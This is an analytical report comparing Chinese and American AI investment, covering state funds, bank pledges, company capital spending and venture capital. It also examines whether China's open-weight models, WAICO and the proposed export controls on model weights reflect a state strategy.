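In March 2025 China's state planning agency announced a national guidance fund, which uses government seed money to attract outside capital. The agency expected the fund to draw nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) from local governments and private investors over 20 years, for several technologies including AI.

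The Bank of China, one of the largest state-owned banks, made the biggest pledge specifically for AI. In January 2025 it promised companies throughout the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year. But banks mostly provide loans, which borrowers must repay with interest, and the bank would probably have lent to some of these companies anyway. The pledge still matters as a sign of state direction, because a bank pursuing a national priority may lend to companies that other lenders would refuse.

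Vouchers for computing power cost much less. If all of China's 5,000 or so AI companies received $200,000 each, the usual maximum, the total would be about $1 billion. Some cities offer more, but even several times that total would be small compared with American private spending.

### The $184 billion estimate

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Chinese government venture capital funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

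The economists started with 1,863 government funds and used business registration records to find out what the funds owned. Because 73 per cent of the money went into other funds first, they traced it through up to four layers of shareholdings until they reached companies that produced goods or services.

They defined AI companies broadly, searching the business descriptions of about 80 million registered firms for keywords that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning". They found about 1.4 million AI firms, which could include companies that install factory machinery. State-owned enterprises and state banks also contribute to the funds, so not all of the $184 billion came from government budgets.

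The estimate is also too low because it ends in mid-2023, before most of the current boom, and leaves out loans, cheap land and computing vouchers. But little of the $184 billion could have gone to training the most capable models, since the leading start-ups were only a few years old or did not yet exist.

The funds' other choices do not suggest a national push for AI. About 23 per cent of their investment went to AI companies, against 21 per cent for private venture capital funds. If Beijing had told its funds to put AI above everything else, their share should have been much higher than that of profit-seeking investors. The government funds were also more active in poorer inland provinces and tended to choose companies with weaker records. Companies backed by private funds had written about three times as much software before the investment.

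Software output at companies backed by Chinese state funds had grown by about 500 per cent by the end of 2023, faster than at companies backed by private funds, though from a lower starting point. Where a company received both kinds of investment, the government usually invested first. Beraja and colleagues think private investors took this as a sign of official approval, so the state funds may have influenced more investment than they made themselves.

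### What Chinese companies spend

Alibaba and Tencent publish their capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. From April to June 2026 Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan and Tencent 52.8 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), which estimates that at least 80 per cent of the combined total was for AI.

From July to September, Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on capex and Tencent spent 81.4 billion, more than Tencent had spent in all of 2025. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that both companies had negative free cash flow, meaning their operations did not bring in enough cash to cover their capex. Forecasters had not expected spending this high. In May, 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元* put expectations for Tencent's capex at 90 billion to 100 billion yuan for the whole year.

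ByteDance does not publish its accounts, so its figures come from unnamed people. It first planned to spend 160 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, then raised this to more than 200 billion (about $30 billion), according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the title is in Singapore dollars) later reported that the company was discussing spending as much as US$70 billion that year, compared with about $25 billion in 2025. These figures were preliminary, and the company adjusts them at least every quarter.

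The three companies are paying for this mainly with their own profits and money from investors and banks. ByteDance expected to cover much of its spending from its roughly $50 billion profit in 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) adds that demand from banks was strong enough for the company to borrow more than planned. Alibaba began a $10 billion sale of new shares in August to pay for computing infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. State banks dominate Chinese banking and may have provided part of ByteDance's loan, but a company that could count on government money for its data centres would have little reason to sell shares.

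Company promises are no more reliable than government ones. On 17 November 2026, an Alibaba Cloud executive said the company's capital spending on AI over the next five years would far exceed the 380 billion yuan it had promised in 2025 (HK01, *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心*, 2026). Two days later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that the company might lower both its capital spending and its data-centre capacity target (HK01, *阿里ADR早段升3.6% 季度資本性支出飆六成 管理層擬降支出目標*).

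### What American companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion on capex in 2026, by a count after their first-quarter results. Chan put the total at $650 billion in testimony to Congress that April. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts it at $640 billion or more in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

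Most of this money is already spent. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion in the first nine months, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for that quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the money went on chips and data centres.

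Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the U.S. government "is not directing" the companies' investments (Allen (2025)). He thought the best explanation for the spending was that executives such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AI to match all human cognitive abilities within five to ten years.

Investment in start-ups adds to the American lead. The OECD found that venture capital funds put $194 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $13.9 billion into Chinese ones. The American total for that one year is more than Beraja and colleagues traced from Chinese government funds to AI companies over more than two decades, though the two studies define AI companies differently. Big Chinese platforms pay for much of their AI out of other income, and the OECD figures don't count that spending.

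American spending announcements need the same caution as Chinese ones. RAND contrasts China's private investment with OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, which it lists at $100–500 billion. That figure was also a promise, and some of the money will overlap with other companies' capital spending.

### Putting the figures side by side

The table converts 2026 figures at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar and older ones at about 7.2.

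| Money | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China: state** | | | |
| National AI fund | $8.2 billion | Several years | Announced; shares in AI start-ups |
| Chip fund, third phase | $48 billion | Several years | Announced; shares in chip companies of all kinds |
| National guidance fund | About $140 billion | 20 years | Hoped for, mostly from other investors; shares in several industries |
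| Bank of China pledge | About $140 billion | Five years | Announced; mostly loans; the whole AI industry |
| Government venture funds | $184 billion | 2000–2023 | Invested; shares in AI companies, broadly defined |
| **China: private** | | | |
| Alibaba | $18 billion | April–September 2026 | Spent; buildings and equipment, for all its businesses |
| Tencent | $20 billion | April–September 2026 | Spent; buildings and equipment, for all its businesses |
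| ByteDance | $30–70 billion | 2026 | Planned, by unnamed sources; data centres and other infrastructure |
| Venture capital | $13.9 billion | 2025 | Invested; shares in AI companies |
| **United States: private** | | | |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | 2026 | Over $515 billion spent by September, the rest planned; buildings and equipment, for all their businesses |
| Venture capital | $194 billion | 2025 | Invested; shares in AI companies |

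The claim of Chinese mobilization looks strongest when only government money is compared. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study by Beraja and colleagues, puts the state funds' investments in all industries at $912 billion over a decade. If 23 per cent of that went to AI, the funds invested about $20 billion a year in it. The Bank of China's pledge adds about $28 billion a year, bringing the total to $48 billion. Beraja and colleagues cite about $6 billion of US federal money for AI research over two years, or $3 billion a year, and the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024. Even if none of that overlaps, the American total is about $5 billion a year, so the Chinese state appears to spend nearly ten times as much.

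That ratio treats loans and shares, which the state may recover with a profit, as if they were research grants. It also mixes different years and leaves out both governments' spending on chips, including tens of billions of dollars in American subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022.

The least favourable comparison sets the AI fund's $8.2 billion against $730 billion, the midpoint of the American companies' latest spending plans, and makes America appear to spend 89 times as much. This is just as misleading, because it compares one small public fund with nearly all the capital spending of four of the world's largest companies.

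Comparing companies with companies in the same year is fairer. The investment bank Jefferies put the combined capex of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent at 126 billion yuan in the second quarter, up 95 per cent on the first, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力，BAT二季度资本开支同比增105%，长期投入仍较美国同业克制* (2026). That implies about 65 billion yuan in the first quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the three will have spent about $68 billion in 2026. ByteDance's $30–70 billion brings the total to roughly $100–140 billion, so the four American companies are spending about five to seven times as much. If the $48 billion a year of Chinese state money is added to the higher total, the American companies are still spending nearly four times as much, even though some of that money is bank loans that probably pay for the same data centres.

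The gap between Chinese and American capital spending is much smaller as a share of sales. By Jefferies' figures, Chinese cloud companies spent 25 per cent of their sales on capex in the second quarter and American ones 33 per cent. In the third quarter, Tencent and Google each spent about 40 per cent. The Chinese companies are smaller, but their executives seem to be betting on AI almost as heavily as American ones.

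### Has China outspent America?

Alexandr Wang testified in July 2023 that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Fox News reported this as a comparison between the two governments, but Time reported that "China" was outspending "the U.S.", which sounds like a claim about whole countries.

Wang's source supports neither version. He relied on an article by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), which reported a forecast by the market research firm IDC that spending in China's AI industry would reach $14.75 billion in 2023, about a tenth of the world total. That figure covers the whole market, which is mostly companies buying AI. An earlier IDC forecast, *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022), ranked China second in the world, with about 9 per cent of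 global AI investment.

Wang seems to have mistakenly compared the entire Chinese market with American public spending alone. A third of $14.75 billion is about $4.9 billion, which is close to the rough total for the American government above. If he had compared the two whole markets using IDC's figures, he would have found China behind.

Wang's argument is strongest on military spending. According to Defense One (2023), he said that the Chinese military spent 1 to 2 per cent of its budget on AI and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The Chinese share is ten times the American one, but the Pentagon's budget was nearly four times China's official one, at about $820 billion against $225 billion. Wang's percentages therefore come to $2.3–4.5 billion for China and $0.8–1.6 billion for the United States, or a little under three times as much. China's true military budget is probably larger than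 the official one, which would widen the gap.

Wang's unsourced 2025 ratio of ten was for "AI implementation and adoption". The governments-only comparison above also comes to nearly ten, but only by counting loans and shares, which most people would not call adopting AI. Government purchases fit his phrase better. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government procurement of AI at $5.6 billion a year, so Wang's ratio would hold only if the American government spent $560 million. The Pentagon alone had asked for more than three times that, though some of the money was for research.

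The Chinese government probably spends more on AI than the American government, especially if state investment counts as spending. But that is a much weaker claim than saying China outspends America.

A former senior Pentagon official told Defense One that China "will be able to outspend us if they choose to do so". This claim about what China could do is harder to dismiss. Matching the American companies' $730 billion would have taken about 4 per cent of China's economic output, or roughly a sixth of what Chinese governments spend in a year through their main budget. Xi could find much of that money by cutting other programmes, and no elected legislature could stop him.

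### Lower prices and the shortage of chips

A dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar buys in the United States, and data centres are much cheaper to build in China. Ke Yan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, said that the spending gap between Chinese and American technology companies was "narrower than headline figures suggest" after adjusting for local costs.

The World Bank's estimates of purchasing power imply that money goes nearly twice as far in China across the whole economy. That ratio does not apply to most of the cost of a data centre, because land, labour and construction are cheaper in China but Nvidia chips are not. If chips and other internationally traded equipment make up 60 per cent of the cost, and everything else costs half as much in China, a Chinese company's dollar would buy as much as $1.25 spent in America. The American lead would then shrink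 from 5–7 times to roughly 4–6 times. Even if the state money were added and everything cost half as much in China, American companies would still be spending nearly twice as much as China.

Chinese companies may also pay more than American ones for some of their equipment, since they have to use smugglers, middlemen or foreign data centres to get the best chips. Spending can rise because prices rise, even if effort doesn't. ByteDance raised its 2026 budget partly because memory chips had become more expensive, and Alibaba gave component prices as one reason for its higher capital spending.

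Computing power is therefore a better measure than money of what a country can train, because two companies with equal budgets can end up with very different amounts of it. Allen calls the disparity in computing power "almost certainly the largest single advantage" America has over China (CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He thought that without American export controls, China might well have been first to build a cluster of a million AI chips. This is speculation from a supporter of the controls, but a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business also named limited resources as the company's worst problem.

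The newest American rules have made money even less useful for Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report from December 2026, describes how the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers because they may lose access to data centres abroad. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget. But Chinese chipmakers cannot meet the demand, so some of the money may go unspent for a while. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

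Computing power is also an imperfect measure. Smuggled and rented chips are hard to count, and better methods can get more out of the same hardware, as Chinese labs have shown by staying within months of the American frontier. But efficient labs still need hardware. The commentator in 虎嗅网 pointed out that the first thing DeepSeek did after raising money was build a large data centre.

The shortage of advanced chips limits what Beijing could achieve by mobilizing. If it spent another $100 billion on AI next year, it could quickly hire researchers and build power stations and data centres, but it could not fill those data centres with advanced chips until Huawei and its suppliers learned to make many more of them. State money can speed that up, so the chip fund may matter more to a future Chinese AGI project than the much smaller AI fund.

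## Whether China's open-weight models are a state strategy

Chinese companies give away the models they train despite a shortage of chips. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (July 2026), Chinese labs supply nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models. Some Americans see this as a state plan to gain influence abroad, one that would not depend on reaching AGI first.

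### The alleged plan

The suspected plan is for Chinese companies to offer capable models free or very cheaply, so that foreign businesses and governments build services on them and come to depend on Chinese suppliers. The models' answers would then spread the Party's version of events, and Chinese ways of building AI would become international standards.

Yoon made an early version of this argument in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, a Financial Times commentary of March 2025, writing that free models could be "a powerful weapon in the US-China tech war" because American companies that depend on subscriptions would struggle to compete. The same month, OpenAI's Lehane called DeepSeek state-subsidized, state-controlled and freely available. Anthropic warned in its 2028 paper that China could make up for weaker models by driving "global adoption of subsidized,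 low-cost AI". It compared this with the "Huawei playbook" of selling equipment that is cheap and good enough, and expected Chinese data centres abroad to give the Party influence over those markets. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, wrote that America's bet on the most capable models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

Free models undercut the closed ones that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The American start-up founder bturtel benefits from open-weight models, because the start-up trains its products on them, but still worries about dependence in *Flooding the AI Frontier*. The founder compares cheap models with the subsidized imports that undercut American factories and wiped out skills along with jobs. This could happen "whether intentional or not", so the warning does not depend on Beijing having a plan.

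Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* makes the strongest claim about intentions. It describes Beijing's bet on open weights as part of a national strategy to protect China against American chip controls, create more demand for Chinese chips and carry Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, lists a mix of state and company motives: cheap training, national prestige, the wish to undercut American labs, state-led capital that absorbs the costs, and a long-term attempt to sell Chinese cloud services.

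Adopting a downloadable model creates less dependence than the comparison with Huawei implies. A country with a Huawei phone network needs Huawei's spare parts and updates, but a company that has downloaded a Qwen model can keep running it whatever Alibaba or Beijing does because, as Transpacifica points out, nobody can limit a released model on someone else's server. The company depends on China only for the next version. Anthropic's scenario avoids this objection because it is mostly about Chinese data centres, whose customers would depend on the owner.

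### What the state has endorsed

Beijing has endorsed open source since at least 2017, when the State Council's AI plan named "Open-Source and Open" as one of its basic principles. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects, and at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Scientific American quotes that phrase and warns that open weights are not the same as open source. Developers who release weights, including Chinese labs, usually keep the training data and code private, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes fuller openness as uncommon.

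Xi used the same conference to launch the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. According to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026), no country publicly joined for a year, and then 29 signed the founding agreement together. They included ten African countries, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, but no major Western democracy. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives WAICO's purpose as making AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first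 to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

WAICO meets a real demand. AI Central cites an academic comparison with 15 existing AI governance bodies, which found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones focused mainly on development. But Beijing also expects to gain from WAICO. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Chinese offers to lead on AI rules would carry little weight without popular Chinese models, and notes that Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model just before the conference opened. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that analysts who spoke to Reuters also expected the low-cost models and the new organization together to increase China's influence.

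This is good evidence that Beijing wants to use the models' popularity, but much weaker evidence that it planned the releases, because any Chinese start-up would want to launch a product at the country's main AI conference. The aims Xinhua reports also do not oblige members to use Chinese models.

### Companies and state in order

The order of events helps to separate a plan from a later endorsement.

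| Date | Companies | State |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | | Names open source as a principle of its AI plan |
| August–November 2023 | Alibaba, 01.AI and DeepSeek release their first open-weight models | |
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases more than 100 open models with Qwen 2.5 | |
| January–February 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Li Qiang and Xi meet DeepSeek's founder |
| June–August 2025 | Baidu opens its ERNIE 4.5 models | Li proposes WAICO; AI Plus plan endorses open source |
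| April 2026 | Alibaba and Zhipu close some new models; DeepSeek opens V4 | |
| July 2026 | Moonshot opens Kimi K3 | Xi launches WAICO; officials discuss limits on foreign access |
| October 2026 | | Proposes export controls that cover model weights |
| November 2026 | Alibaba withholds its new flagship's weights; Moonshot opens Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ratifies the WAICO agreement |

Chinese companies were releasing weights well over a year before the country's leaders took a close interest. ABI Research's *Chinese Hyperscalers and Model Developers Expand Open-Source AI Contributions* describes Alibaba, Tencent and 01.AI as active in open-source AI before R1 appeared. They were partly following an American example. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that many early Chinese models started from open ones such as Meta's Llama. China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by R1's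 success, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), and then invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings. They would probably have been less surprised if they had planned the open releases as a campaign.

The 2017 principle complicates this, because companies already knew that the state approved of openness. But it was a general statement from a time when open source mostly meant software. Some later releases did serve state aims directly. The state-owned China Telecom openly released TeleChat2-115B and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips, which is what the national strategy described by the Jamestown Foundation would call for.

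The founders give other reasons for releasing their models openly. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in July 2024 that his company lost little by publishing, earned respect and attracted talented people, and he called it a cultural choice more than a commercial one. Tang Jie of Zhipu wants the most advanced capabilities to be open to as many people as possible, according to a Japanese news summary. These statements deserve some caution, since idealism helps a founder's reputation as much as patriotism does, but there are also plain business reasons for open release.

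The largest commercial incentive to release open-weight models is cloud computing. Running a big model takes expensive hardware and expertise that most customers lack, so they rent both. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, compared this to paying for a hotel room and its services instead of building the hotel, according to *China's AI firms scaled up on open source models*. A free Qwen model brings customers to Alibaba's cloud. Baidu had a similar reason to release ERNIE, although its chief executive had openly doubted open source. The release let Baidu attract developers to its own chips and software tools, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

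Start-ups gain from open release in other ways. A little-known lab finds it hard to hire, and a speaker in the interview *Can open-source beat OpenAI?* points out that a good open model shows researchers that the lab does serious work. Foreign customers who would hesitate to send data to a Chinese server can run the model on their own machines, which also saves computing power for companies short of chips.

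The Takshashila Institution disputes the last of these reasons, arguing that China has a surplus of computing capacity for answering users' requests rather than a shortage. Both can be true, since many Chinese clusters of older chips stand idle while labs compete for advanced ones. Its claim that state-led capital absorbs the cost of free models is harder to accept, because DeepSeek has relied on its parent company's money and Alibaba sold shares to pay for computing.

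### Use outside China

Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers there upload more new models adapted from Chinese models than from American ones. Chatham House cites a newspaper count of nearly one billion downloads for Qwen alone. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found a narrow margin in the year to August 2025, with Chinese models receiving about 17 per cent of downloads and American ones about 16.

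Download counts exaggerate use, because one company's automated systems may download the same model thousands of times without ever offering it to customers. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, is a better measure. Its 2025 study with Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models grew from about 1 per cent of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks, and averaged about 13 per cent over the year. These shares are also biased, because OpenRouter's users like to switch between models, while most large companies buy directly from an American developer.

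Businesses still prefer closed models, according to Anthropic, which has a stake in the comparison. Well-known American companies such as Airbnb and Perplexity have used Chinese models, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that Zhipu sells through Amazon's cloud. But Qian warns that Americans worried about losing to China mistake such examples for the general pattern. An investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) said in October that American companies' losses would come mainly in the future, through a possible shift in market share and revenue.

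### Censored answers

China's content rules for chatbots also affect foreign users. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants foreigners to choose American models, but anyone can check the finding by asking the models the same questions.

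People who download the weights can undo some of the bias. Perplexity once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove the censorship, as Ding noted in ChinAI. The New York Times explains that such a repair is possible because early Chinese models were built on models like Llama, whose training text came partly from Reddit and Wikipedia and included information that China censors. The Chinese developers had to teach their models to avoid that information. A government that mainly wanted to spread its views would do better with an app that only its own companies can change.

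Few users will go to that trouble, though, and a student who asks a Chinese model about Taiwan may not know that the answer needs checking. The bias hardly matters for other uses, such as answering Airbnb customers' questions about bookings.

Some critics also fear that Chinese AI will make other governments more repressive. Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet technology has this effect. They argue that the open internet did not free China, Russia or Iran, and that a more controlled one should not turn governments towards repression if they have not already chosen it. Surveillance systems may be different, because governments buy them for that purpose.

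### The turn towards closed models

In 2026 some Chinese labs stopped releasing the weights of their best models, which offers a test of the two explanations. If Beijing wanted influence through free models, officials should have pressed the labs to keep releasing their best work. If the labs wanted customers, they should have started charging once they had enough users, and companies with a cloud business to sell through should have done so first.

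Events in the spring mostly fit the commercial explanation. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud, and Zhipu kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ByteDance had also kept its leading video model private. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the shift to the need to make money. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other labs kept releasing weights, and Zhipu later opened GLM-5.2. MiniMax took a middle course, changing its licence so that anyone who makes money from its model has to pay. Transpacifica concluded from this pattern that Alibaba had made a business decision without government influence.

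There is no sign that officials asked Alibaba to reverse its decision. That counts against a strict plan but not against a looser one. Beijing could gain influence from models that are merely good enough, as Huawei did with its equipment, and enough such models remained free.

Officials did begin to intervene that summer, but mainly to restrict the models. The commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, both closed and open, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. At the July conference, lab leaders still told the Asia Society's visitors that they felt no government pressure to close their models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) suggested that the labs might be too confident.

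The draft export controls of 16 October justified that doubt. They would require a licence to export a large model's weights or source code if the model met any of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out.

- Its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model had reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
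- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Four Chinese models had passed this mark, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some recognized measure, such as general ability, safety or volume of use. The draft does not say whose ranking counts.

The licences are still a proposal, but companies have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement. The Beijing law firm JT&N stresses that registration is not a licence but a way for the government to know what is leaving the country. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim registration system and thinks Beijing is gathering information before it decides what to control.

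The ministry also wanted to protect open releases. The simpler licences it promised for open-source technology would be automatic, and technology that is already public would be exempt, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The analyst Alex Colville, cited in Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), thought it unclear what this would mean in practice. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as showing that Beijing could stop the flow of models if it chose. If so, the state was claiming a power over open models that it had mostly not used while they gained users worldwide.

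Companies' behaviour after October is harder to interpret, because they now have to consider the rules as well as their revenue. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, a Bloomberg story of November 2026, report that Alibaba unveiled its newest Qwen flagship without releasing its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' hacking skills. Alibaba may have wanted to avoid a licence, or it may simply have wanted paying customers again. Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month. Six weeks after the ministry had proposed to license open models, the Party's newspaper was still promoting them. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) celebrated Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open-source model in the world.

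### The American response

The United States led in open models at first. Meta's Llama was the usual choice for developers until Qwen overtook it, and Mark Zuckerberg has since called for lower US barriers to open models so that American ones can compete with Chinese ones. Google and OpenAI also offer open models, though Brookings describes them as scaled-down versions.

Nvidia has made the largest recent effort. In March 2026 it formed the Nemotron Coalition with developers including Mistral AI, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab to build advanced open models. Nvidia's motive resembles Alibaba's, since it sells chips and gains when more people run AI on their own machines. In October, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection both released open models for businesses. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Reflection had more than 40 partners, including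 Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

The US government has encouraged open models for openly strategic reasons. The AI Action Plan described them as having "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and in July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote exports of a complete American "stack" of chips, data centres, models and applications. If official praise and national advantage are enough to make China's open models a state strategy, America's are one too. Ding calls an all-American or all-Chinese stack fanciful because companies already mix American and Chinese technology.

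American restrictions may also have helped the Chinese developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately tell where its users were, so it briefly shut the models down worldwide. Washington later eased the limits on Fable, but foreign businesses had learned that they could suddenly lose access to an American closed model, which cannot happen with a model they have already downloaded. By July, according to Trivium China, Washington was also moving to restrict the use of Chinese open models in the United States, just as Beijing was considering how much to limit their export.
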